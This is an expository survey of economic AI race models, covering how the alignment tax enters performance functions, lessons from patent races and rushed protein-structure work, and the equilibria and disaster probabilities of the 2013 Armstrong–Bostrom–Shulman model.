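# How safety investment enters the performance function in AI race models

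## The parts of an AI race model and the places where safety can enter

An AI race model is a mathematical description of several developers competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Economists and AI governance researchers use such models to study the worry that a developer that invests in safety may fall behind one that does not, and that competition may then push all developers to take less care than any would take alone. This worry only arises if investing in safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. Models usually represent that disadvantage in the performance function, the rule that determines a developer's strength or speed from its capability, resources and safety choice.

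### Teams, choices and payoffs

Most of these models share a basic structure, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out compactly in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and knowledge. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret c as the speed at which a team could develop AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s, the probability that its system causes no disaster if the team wins. A team with s = 0.9 accepts a one in ten chance of disaster if it wins. This is a strong simplification, since no real developer can measure its own s directly, but it lets a modeller treat caution as a quantity that a team can trade against other things.

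The performance function combines c and s into a performance p. Another rule determines the winner from all the teams' performances, and the payoffs represent how much each team values each outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues scale the payoffs so that every team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. A team that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster and so is worth 0.6. A firm that expects to earn nothing in second place also has a high e, even if it does not hate its rivals. A team gains s − (1 − e)s = es by winning rather than losing to a rival with the same probability s of avoiding disaster. With s = 0.9 and e = 0.4, the gain is 0.36.

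Some models leave out enmity and instead assign a loss to disaster. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the winner gets 1, the losers get 0, and every team gets −d if there is a disaster. Shifting and rescaling these payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 and victory 1 gives the losers d/(1 + d), which is equivalent to an enmity of e = 1/(1 + d). If the loss from disaster is 1.5 times the value of winning, for example, e = 0.4.

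The last part is a prediction of what the teams will choose. Nearly all the models use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two equally capable teams can each be careful (s = 1) or hasty (s = 0.7). A hasty team always beats a careful one, and if both teams make the same choice, a coin toss decides the winner. The payoffs to one team are as follows.

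| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if e = 1 | Payoff if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.35 | 0.56 |

With e = 1, a team gets a higher payoff from haste whatever its rival does, so in the only equilibrium both teams are hasty, though both would do better if both were careful. The disaster probability, which is the chance in equilibrium that the race ends in a catastrophe shared by all, is 0.3. With e = 0.4, a team does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful (0.80 for care against 0.70 for haste) or hasty (0.56 for haste against 0.42 for care). There are therefore two equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs or how teams reach it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might repeatedly reduce its safety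 a little in response to the others, until no team wants to go further.

### The alignment tax

In the example above, the hastier team wins the race by assumption. A fuller model has to include how much a team loses by being careful. This loss, usually called the alignment tax or safety tax, is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. Its size is written τ (tau).

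Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the talk also appeared online as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). In a comment on the October post, Rohin Shah described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and noted that Christiano's diagram applied it only to alignment, which is getting a system to try to do the right thing, and not to making the system competent at it. Race modellers use the term more broadly, for whatever a team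 must give up to raise s.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety, counts developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax, as well as money. At one extreme there is no tax, so an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit. Between these extremes, Christiano distinguishes developers' willingness to pay the tax from researchers' efforts to reduce it. In a race model, paying the tax means choosing a higher s while τ stays fixed, whereas reducing it means lowering τ, after which the teams choose s again.

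A tax could also be negative. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post on early language-model experiments, reports Anthropic's finding that training on human ratings made its small models worse on a wide range of tests, while its larger ones did as well as before or better. The post also raises the objection that this training may provide too little safety to count, in which case its effect on performance is weak evidence about the tax for making a far more capable system safe. Race models concern that larger tax, and they mostly take τ to be positive.

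### Three ways to write the cost

According to the same blog post, precautions might delay a project's deployment, make the project more expensive, or lower its performance. Race models contain a counterpart to each of these effects.

Lower performance is the easiest to write down. The modeller subtracts safety from capability:

p = c − τs

Armstrong and colleagues use this form with τ = 1. A team with c = 2 and s = 0.8 then has a performance of 1.2 and loses to a less capable, less careful team with c = 1.5 and s = 0.2, whose performance is 1.3. Similarly, a roll cage slows a racing car on every lap, however rich the car's owner is. In a related form called drag, p = c(1 − τs), safety removes a share of capability instead of a set amount. With τ = 0.25 and s = 0.8, every team loses a fifth of its capability, so a strong team loses more than a weak one in absolute terms. Drag also fits LessWrong's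 extremes, because a fully safe team keeps all its capability at τ = 0 and none at τ = 1.

Expense leads to a different formula. A team has a budget X of money, staff or computing power and divides it between safety work (Xₛ) and performance work (Xₚ):

Xₚ = X − Xₛ, and p = B·Xₚ^β

Here B and β are constants. Safety spending lowers performance only by taking money that could have bought computing power. The size of the loss depends on β, the elasticity, which is the percentage change in performance caused by a one percent change in computing power. If β = 0.5, one percent more computing power raises performance by about half a percent, and doubling performance takes four times the computing power. Let B = 1 and the budget X = 100. A team that ignores safety reaches a performance of 10. A team that spends 36 on safety has 64 left and reaches 8, so spending 36% of the budget on safety lowers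 performance by 20%. The formula has no separate τ, and the safety tax is the two points of lost performance.

Jensen and colleagues use these power laws for computing power, but they let teams buy as much of it as they like at a price r instead of dividing a fixed total. A team can therefore add safety without taking anything away from performance work, and the cost appears in its payoff, not in the performance function. In their formula for safety, better performance also makes a system harder to secure, with an elasticity of −θ, so at θ = 0.5 a 10% rise in performance cuts the output of safety work by about 5%. They treat a high θ as a large safety tax, and a low or negative θ as a small tax or none. Self-driving cars might have a low or negative θ, since few customers would buy a fast car that is unsafe. Many experiments with neural networks support the power law for performance. The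 evidence for the safety power law is much thinner, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, and comes from a few benchmarks.

Delay leaves the quality of the system alone and moves its date:

T = T₀ + τs

T₀ is the time a team would need with no precautions, and the team with the smallest T finishes first. Precautions add time without making the team less capable, just as checking the tyres before a long journey delays a driver without slowing the car. Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) compares a project that cuts every possible corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. It estimates that the careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. That adds at least one year to a two-year project and at least two years to a ten-year one. The estimate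 is based on analogies rather than measurements. For example, surgeons work more slowly on people than they would on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable, and a space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs extraordinary checking beforehand. Some of the analogies are about money instead of time. NASA's nearly bug-free code, which cost a hundred times the usual amount per line, would fit the budget formula at least as well.

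Research rarely has a fixed finishing date, so many models of delay use a hazard rate, usually written λ (lambda), which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. A team with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year has about a 9.5% chance of success in its first year and a 63% chance within ten years, and it takes ten years on average. If a team at 0.2 races a team at 0.1, the faster team wins with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. If the faster team spends one year on safety before it starts, its rival has a 9.5% chance of finishing in that year, and the faster team's chance of winning drops to about 60%.

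τ is an amount of capability under subtraction, a share of capability under drag, and a number of months or years under delay. A "tax of 0.5" in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a "tax of 0.5" in another without conversion if the papers use different formulas.

### Who wins, and who can cause the disaster

A modeller who has settled on a performance function still has to decide how performance turns into victory. Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the highest score win every time. The main alternative is a contest success function, a formula giving each team's chance of winning from all teams' performance. For two teams a common form is

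q₁ = p₁^m / (p₁^m + p₂^m)

where q₁ is the first team's chance of winning and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises that chance. Take performances of 60 and 40. At m = 0 performance is irrelevant and each team has a 50% chance. The stronger team's chance is 60% at m = 1, 69% at m = 2 and 98% at m = 10, and as m grows without limit the best performer always wins. Jensen and colleagues use the formula with m = 1. The race between hazard rates has the same form, with λ in the place of p.

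The winning rule and the performance function are separate choices, but they are not always compatible. Subtracting s from c can produce a negative score, for instance when c = 0.3 and s = 0.8. This is not a problem if the highest score wins, but the ratio formula does not work with negative scores.

Models also differ in which teams can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so the disaster probability is the winner's 1 − s. In Jensen and colleagues' base case, every team carries its own independent risk, and the winner-only rule is a variant. If every team has s = 0.9, the disaster probability under the winner-only rule is 10% regardless of the number of teams, while under independent risks it is 19% with two teams and 41% with five. The choice also affects incentives, because under the winner-only rule a team that is certain to lose endangers nobody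 by being reckless, whereas under independent risks it endangers everyone, itself included.

### Notation

Published papers use the same letters for different things, which is easy to miss because the models look so alike. The notation for the safety level is the most confusing. Jensen and colleagues use s for an unbounded output, the odds that a team causes no disaster. The corresponding probability is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of safety. The table uses z for their quantity so that s is a probability throughout.

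| Symbol | Meaning | Other uses in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | |
| c | Capability before any cost of safety | |
| s | Safety level, from 0 to 1 | Speed of development; unbounded safety output |
| z | Unbounded safety output, with s = z/(1 + z) | Jensen and colleagues write s |
| τ | Size of the alignment tax | Share of profits pledged to good causes in Bova and colleagues |
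| p | Performance | A probability |
| q | Chance of winning | |
| m | Decisiveness | |
| e | Enmity | Base of natural logarithms, written exp in the sections that follow |
| d | Cost of a disaster to a team | |
| X, Xₛ, Xₚ | Total budget, safety share, performance share | |
| T | Time to completion | |
| λ | Hazard rate | Factors that rescale profits and enmity in Bova and colleagues |

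## Patent races and the choice between speed and quality, 1979 to 2025

AI race models take their hazard rates, and much of their reasoning about leaders and followers, from economists' work on patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to finish gets the patent. The early patent-race models have no counterpart to safety, because the invention is equally good whenever it arrives. Separate work on product development introduced quality, with firms that launch earlier releasing a worse product.

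### Buying a hazard rate

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, each of n identical firms makes a single investment x at the start, which buys it a hazard rate of discovery λ. More money buys a higher rate, though eventually with diminishing returns. As in any race between hazard rates, a firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate, λ / (λ + a), where a is the total for its rivals. Its expected profit is

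W·λ / (λ + a + r) − x

Here W is the value of the prize on the day of discovery and r is the discount rate, the rate at which a firm marks down later income. The discount rate appears in the formula exactly where another firm's hazard rate would, so discounting has the same effect as adding a rival with hazard rate r.

Loury found that once a race has at least two firms, each further entrant makes every firm invest less, because an extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning and therefore its return on investment. The firms' combined hazard rate still rises, so the discovery comes sooner on average.

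Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed only the way firms pay. Instead of a lump sum at the start, a firm pays x per year until somebody wins, and its expected profit (leaving out any fixed cost of entry) becomes

(W·λ − x) / (λ + a + r)

With this formula, each firm invests more when it has more rivals. Extra rivals still reduce its chance of winning, but they also shorten the race, so the firm expects to pay its annual costs for fewer years.

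To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the prize is worth $100 million, r is 0.1, and a firm must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate. Costs in both models are such that a firm with no rivals chooses a hazard rate of 0.1.

| Firms | Lump sum: spending per firm | Lump sum: expected years to discovery | Running cost: spending per firm per year | Running cost: expected years to discovery |
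|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5m | 10 | $3.3m | 10 |
| 2 | $11.0m | 5.3 | $4.6m | 4.2 |
| 4 | $7.7m | 3.2 | $5.8m | 1.9 |

Competition brings the discovery forward in both models. It makes each firm try harder in only one of them, and that difference comes entirely from how the models define the cost.

Loury also found that firms spend more than would maximise their joint profit, because each ignores how its speed reduces its rivals' chances. In the two-firm lump-sum example, each firm spends $11 million, but would spend about $6.1 million if the two maximised joint profit. Free entry adds further waste because too many firms join the race. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. They added that research may be too fast and yet involve too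 little risk-taking. By risk they meant the uncertainty of a research project, not the danger to the public that is the worry with AI.

### Leaders and followers

In all three of these models, a firm chooses its investment once. Reinganum objected in 1982 that a firm facing an uncertain discovery date should be able to adjust its spending as time passes without a winner, and built a model that allows this. But past spending in her model still doesn't affect the current chance of success, so no firm can be ahead of another, even if it has worked for five years and its rival has just started.

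Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), let a firm's hazard rate rise with its accumulated experience. They assumed that one firm racing alone would profit, that two firms would lose money if both stayed to the end, and that a firm that stopped could not return. Under these conditions, the firm that started first races unopposed, even if it started only a day earlier.

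Early in a patent race, both firms lose money because their chance of success is too low to cover their costs. Once a firm has enough experience, continuing is worthwhile even if its rival continues too. The leader reaches this point first and will never quit after that. The follower would still lose money by staying, so it would have to leave. Since both firms can foresee this, the follower gains nothing by waiting for the leader to quit, and it drops out at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε is an arbitrarily small head start. The follower drops out even though it might get lucky and win if it stayed.

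The result depends on the leader staying ahead. A firm with a week's lead that stops for a month to check its work ends up three weeks behind, which gives its rival the advantage. A small lead can therefore deter a rival and still be too small to leave time for any caution.

Fudenberg and colleagues then allowed leapfrogging, in which the follower can become the leader. Suppose research has two stages, each with a hazard rate of 0.2, and the patent is again worth $100 million with r = 0.1. The first stage costs $7 million a year and the second $5 million. A firm alone in the second stage has an expected profit of (0.2 × 100 − 5)/(0.1 + 0.2) = $50 million, and two firms there have $30 million each. While both are in the first stage, each has a 0.2 chance per year of reaching a position worth $50 million. This chance is worth $10 million a year and costs $7 million, so both compete. Once one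 firm reaches the second stage, the other would be paying $7 million a year for a 0.2 chance at $30 million, which is worth only $6 million, so it quits and the intense competition ends abruptly.

Delayed information has a similar effect. If firms see each other's spending only after a lag, a follower can catch up before the leader reacts, so it has a reason to stay in the race. As the lag approaches zero, the outcome returns to ε-preemption.

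Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied firms that observe and respond to each other's progress, and how falling behind discourages them. In their 1987 model of a race with random progress, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. If caution takes time, the pressure to skip it should be greatest when two developers are nearly level.

### Launching early or launching well

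In these models, a firm cannot trade quality for speed, because no version of the invention is better than another. Models of product development include this choice. In *New Product Development* (1996), Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho modelled a firm that improves a product over several stages while the time left to sell it runs out. They found that a firm that becomes faster at making improvements always launches a better product, but does not necessarily launch it earlier. In *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs* (1997), Bayus added development costs to the trade-off and distinguished between catching up with a rival already on the market and trying to get there first.

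Rivalry does not always lead to rushing in these models. In *Better Late than Early* (1995), Dutta, Lach and Rustichini found equilibria in which one firm enters early with a low-quality product while the other keeps developing, enters later with a better one and earns more. This outcome requires a market with room for two products. Waiting is much less attractive when the first to finish takes most of the reward.

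Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed that second case with a model of scientists racing to publish. Two scientists may be working on the same project without knowing how far along the other is. Each chooses how long to work on it, m, and longer work gives higher quality Q(m), which runs from 0 to 1. The project also has a potential P, meaning how much credit a perfect version would bring. A scientist's expected payoff is

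exp(−r·m) · P · Q(m) · (expected share of the credit)

The scientist who finishes first gets a larger share of the reward than the one who finishes second. Extra work raises quality, but it delays the reward and increases the chance of finishing second.

To solve the model with numbers, measure m in years and let Q(m) = 1 − exp(−m), so each further 0.69 years of work halves the remaining shortfall in quality. Let r = 0.1, and let the winner get full credit and the runner-up half. Each scientist believes that a rival, if there is one, started at some point within a year of her own start, with every date equally likely. If g is the probability that a rival is working on the project, two scientists who work for equally long each expect a share of 1 − 0.25g. Working slightly longer than the rival reduces that share at a rate of 0.25g per year. As a proportion of the expected share, the cost of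 delay is therefore

ρ = 0.25g / (1 − 0.25g)

A scientist stops when the percentage gain in quality from further work has fallen to r + ρ. With this quality curve, that happens at

Q = 1 / (1 + r + ρ)

A scientist with no possible rival has ρ = 0 and stops at a quality of 1/1.1, or 91%, after 2.4 years. If a rival is certain (g = 1), ρ is 0.33, and she stops at 70% after 1.2 years.

The probability g results from the scientists' choices. Before starting, each invests an amount I, measured in the same units as credit, to get the project going. This is assumed to succeed with probability I/(1 + I). Projects with more potential justify more investment, which makes a rival more likely.

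| Potential of the project | Investment by each scientist | Chance that a rival is in the race | Years of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.25 | 20% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 6.7 | 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 48 | 4 | 80% | 1.35 | 74% |

The most important project gets the least careful work, which is Hill and Stein's central prediction. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the runner-up gets. If the runner-up gets nothing, the scientists on the project in the last row, still facing an 80% chance of a rival, would stop after ten months at a quality of 57%. Closer starting dates also increase the pressure to stop early. If rivals start within six months of each other instead of within a year, and the runner-up again gets half, quality is about 63%.

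### Rushing in structural biology

Hill and Stein tested their predictions on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The archive is unusually well suited to detecting rushed work because it holds measures of quality that do not depend on how interesting or well cited the work is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index: resolution, which is the fineness of detail in the experimental data; how well the proposed structure fits data held back for checking; and how often the structure contains unlikely bond angles. The archive calculates or validates all three, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores.

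The sample has 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein measured a protein's potential by the citations predicted from what scientists knew about it beforehand, such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured time spent as the interval between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. This interval leaves out growing the protein crystal, which is often slow, so they treat their results on time more cautiously than those on quality.

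Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. High-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race for priority, against a base rate of about 6%. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, or 11% faster, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality also fell with potential among projects by the same lead scientist, so the drop is not only due to careless scientists choosing famous problems.

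Important proteins might have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the protein reduced the quality effect by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein's better test compares ordinary labs with structural-genomics groups, which receive public funding to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups described 19% of their structures in a journal article, against 83% for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than in ordinary labs, whereas it should have fallen equally steeply in both if difficulty were the whole explanation. The difference between the two slopes implies that competition made ordinary labs finish high-potential structures over four months sooner, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower. This is probably the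 best single estimate, though it may be too low because the structural-genomics groups do publish sometimes and so may feel some competition.

A survey experiment asked scientists how they would plan hypothetical projects. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, although the drop was 5 to 10% for more substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Respondents in other fields mostly answered in the same direction. The archive data are stronger evidence, because the survey covers only the stated intentions of the minority who replied, and people may be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

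The quality differences are large enough to matter for drug design, which needs a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or finer. About 35% of the ordinary labs' structures in the sample are coarser than that. Later work closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but improving a structure usually means starting again with a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats are counted.

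This rushing took place in races where second place was still fairly well rewarded. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. The model implies that a bigger gap between first and second place would produce more rushing, other things being equal.

### From private losses to a shared disaster

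AI race models kept the hazard rate, the formula for the chance of winning and the idea that careful work lowers that chance more when a rival is close. Other parts of the older models fit AI less well. Hill and Stein's prediction assumes that quality comes from steady effort, and they note that it may fail where quality depends on unpredictable breakthroughs. Some safety research may depend on such breakthroughs. Scientists could also fix a poor protein structure a few years later at a known cost, but AI developers could not undo a catastrophe that way.

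The largest difference from the AI models is who bears the loss. A firm that launches a poor product loses sales, and a scientist who publishes a poor structure loses credit. Some of the harm falls on others, as the cost of repeated protein work shows, but whoever rushed bears a large part of it. In the AI models, a disaster hurts every team, including those that took care.

Suppose both teams in the worked example are certain to be in the race, and let 1 − Q be the probability that a team's project causes a disaster that destroys both teams' rewards. Each team's payoff is now multiplied by its rival's Q as well as its own. A team cannot affect its rival's Q, so its best choice is the same as before, and both stop after 1.2 years at Q = 0.70. The probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.70², or about 51%. Teams choosing together would now count each project's risk twice, once for each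 team it threatens. They would work for 3.0 years and reach Q = 0.95, with a disaster probability of about 9%. Racing now lowers each team's payoff by 35% relative to a joint decision, compared with 13% when poor quality hurt only the team responsible.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that patent-race models leave out this common hazard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds one to a contest between AI labs. With three equal labs, each considers only a third of the danger its own speed creates. But a shared danger can also encourage restraint if developers can watch and respond to each other, because each then has a reason to slow down as long as its rival does too. A model in which each team chooses only once, like the example above, excludes this possibility.

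## Safety subtracted from capability: the 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* drops the hazard rates of the patent-race models and lets each team choose its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues give each of n teams a score

score = c − s

and the highest score wins. Full safety therefore costs one unit of capability, whichever team pays for it. The teams' capabilities are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ (mu). The payoffs are the ones already described: 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster, which only the winner can cause.

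Nick Bostrom described a similar model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a team's performance depends on its capability and a "penalty term" for its precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, points out that if precautions were only a penalty, nobody would take any, with or without competition. The 2013 model includes the benefit of safety in the payoffs, so winning with s = 0.5 is worth half as much as winning with s = 1. Each team therefore weighs a better chance of winning against a less valuable victory, and its choice depends on what it knows about capabilities.

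### When no team knows any capability

In the simplest case, teams don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

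If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ however many teams there are. Winning instead of losing is then worth es, so the expected gain is ε·es/μ. The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway, which are a fraction 1/n of the total. In those, its system is now less safe by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

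es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses s = 1 and the disaster probability is zero. Otherwise, the disaster probability is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses s = 0.75 and the disaster probability is 25%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, but each would get 0.5 if both could commit to full safety.

### When each team knows its own capability

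A team that knows its own capability can adjust its safety accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which all teams use the same rule s(c) to set their safety and a more capable team always has a higher score. A team with capability c then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (c/μ)^(n−1).

If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, scores rise at a rate 1 − s′. A team that cuts its safety by ε can therefore overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own. Balancing the gain from these extra victories against the added danger in the victories it would have had anyway gives

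es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = c

The solution is proportional to c:

s(c) = c/K, where K = en − e + 1

with s = 1 for any team whose capability is K or more.

If e = 1, the race is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Capability corresponds to the item's value to a bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit left after paying. With two bidders and uniformly distributed values, each bids half its value. Likewise, each team in the race gives up half its capability for safety, so s = c/2.

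The most capable team wins, so the disaster probability is the average of 1 − s(c) over the possible values of the highest capability:

- if μ is less than K, it is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K)
- if μ is K or more, it is K^n/((n + 1)μ^n)

In the example with two teams, where e = 1 and μ = 1.5, K is 2. The higher of the two capabilities averages 1.0, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the disaster probability is 50%.

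### When every team knows every capability

With public information, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To match the leader's score, the second team must accept a safety level Δ below the leader's. It would then win a prize worth s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

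s = Δ/e

or s = 1 if the gap is at least e. For example, let the capabilities be 1.2 and 1.0 and let e = 0.4. The leader chooses s = 0.5. The second team chooses 0.3, which gives both a score of 0.7, and a tie goes to the leader. The second team expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing and would get slightly less than 0.3 by cutting its safety further to win. The leader cannot be any safer, because it would then lose.

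Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's safety level. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the second team's, which is (1 − e)Δ/e for gaps smaller than e. The paper recovers the 2013 equilibrium as a limiting case of a model in which the winner is uncertain.

Averaging over all possible gaps gives the disaster probability:

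- if μ is less than e, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))
- if μ is e or more, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n)

In the two-team example, the disaster probability is about 52%. The average gap is 0.5, so the probability would be 50% if the leader could always convert its whole lead into safety. But in 11% of races the gap is more than 1, and the excess adds no safety because the leader is already fully safe.

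### The danger of knowing more

The formulas give the following disaster probabilities for a range of races.

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The paper's best-known result is that teams that know nothing about capabilities are never worse off than teams that know more. If a team doesn't know where it stands, any given cut in safety has only a small chance of deciding the race. Once teams know their capabilities, weak teams see that they need to take risks, or close rivals see that a small cut will be enough to win.

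Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and μ. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When μ is large, the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μ^n. With public information, the danger comes from a close second team, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. This is why public information is so much worse in the last row. At low enmity and low μ the order reverses, because when the second team doesn't much mind losing, the leader can turn even a small lead into a lot of safety. At maximal enmity (e = 1), the paper's formulas make the two equally safe until μ exceeds 1, although Armstrong and colleagues say that private information is safer there.

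Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share more knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements between teams require. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they make the practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, considered openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial, but warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the race. Sharing code brings the teams' capabilities closer together, whereas openness in the 2013 model changes only the teams' knowledge of those capabilities.

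Real developers don't seem to behave as the public-information case predicts. In a forum post about their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI labs regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest significantly in safety. This is fairly weak evidence against the model, because the model predicts some safety whenever there is a capability gap between teams, and because published results may reveal little about a lab's unreleased systems. A stronger reason to doubt the model is that each team chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, where firms can respond to each other, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

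### Rivals and enmity

With no information, going from two teams to five in the table raises the disaster probability from 25% to 70%. The benefit of a small cut in safety does not depend on the number of teams, but the cut raises the risk of disaster only if the team making it wins, which happens a fifth of the time with five teams instead of half. With public information, extra teams do harm by narrowing the average gap between the two most capable teams, which is μ/(n + 1) and falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

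With private information, adding teams can lower the probability of disaster. Each team takes more risk when it has more rivals, but the winner is also less likely to be a weak team. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72%. At μ = 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5%. Armstrong and colleagues don't take this as a reason to split teams up, since splitting would work only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities. They generally favour mergers.

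Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases, except where it is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues propose trust-building, shared technology and joint projects as ways to lower it. Bova and colleagues study a financial method, the windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed the clause in 2020. Let w be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let g measure how bad a donation is in a developer's eyes, on the same scale as enmity. The clause changes the teams' enmity from e to

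e(1 − w)/(1 − wg)

A losing team still gets some value from the donations, so losing hurts less. If the two teams in the first row of the table pledge half the prize and g = 0.4, their enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and the disaster probability with public information falls from 52% to 36%.

Pledging the whole prize brings enmity to zero and makes full safety the equilibrium, but the winner then keeps nothing. Bova and colleagues find that firms may still prefer this. With two firms, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, both gain from a full pledge if g is at most about 0.4. In more dangerous races, firms would accept donations to causes they like less, because they have more to gain from safety.

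### The tax inside μ

Armstrong and colleagues describe μ as the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The researchers see limited scope for changing μ because it depends largely on the technology, although funders could favour approaches to AI that offer little reward for taking risks.

Bova and colleagues interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a higher μ means a lower alignment tax. The average capability is μ/2, and full safety always subtracts 1. At μ = 10, full safety takes a fifth of an average team's capability. At μ = 1.5, it requires a third more capability than an average team has.

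The 2013 paper fixes the tax at 1 and does not include the following rescaling, which makes the tax explicit. Let the score be c − τs. Dividing every score by τ gives c/τ − s and leaves the order of the teams unchanged. This is the original model with capabilities between 0 and μ/τ, so all the earlier formulas apply with μ/τ in place of μ. With no information,

s = μ/(τen)

and teams choose full safety only if τ is at most μ/(en). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the threshold is 0.75. It rises to 1.5 if enmity halves and falls to 0.3 if there are five teams. The tax that developers will pay in full therefore depends on the competition as well as on the technology.

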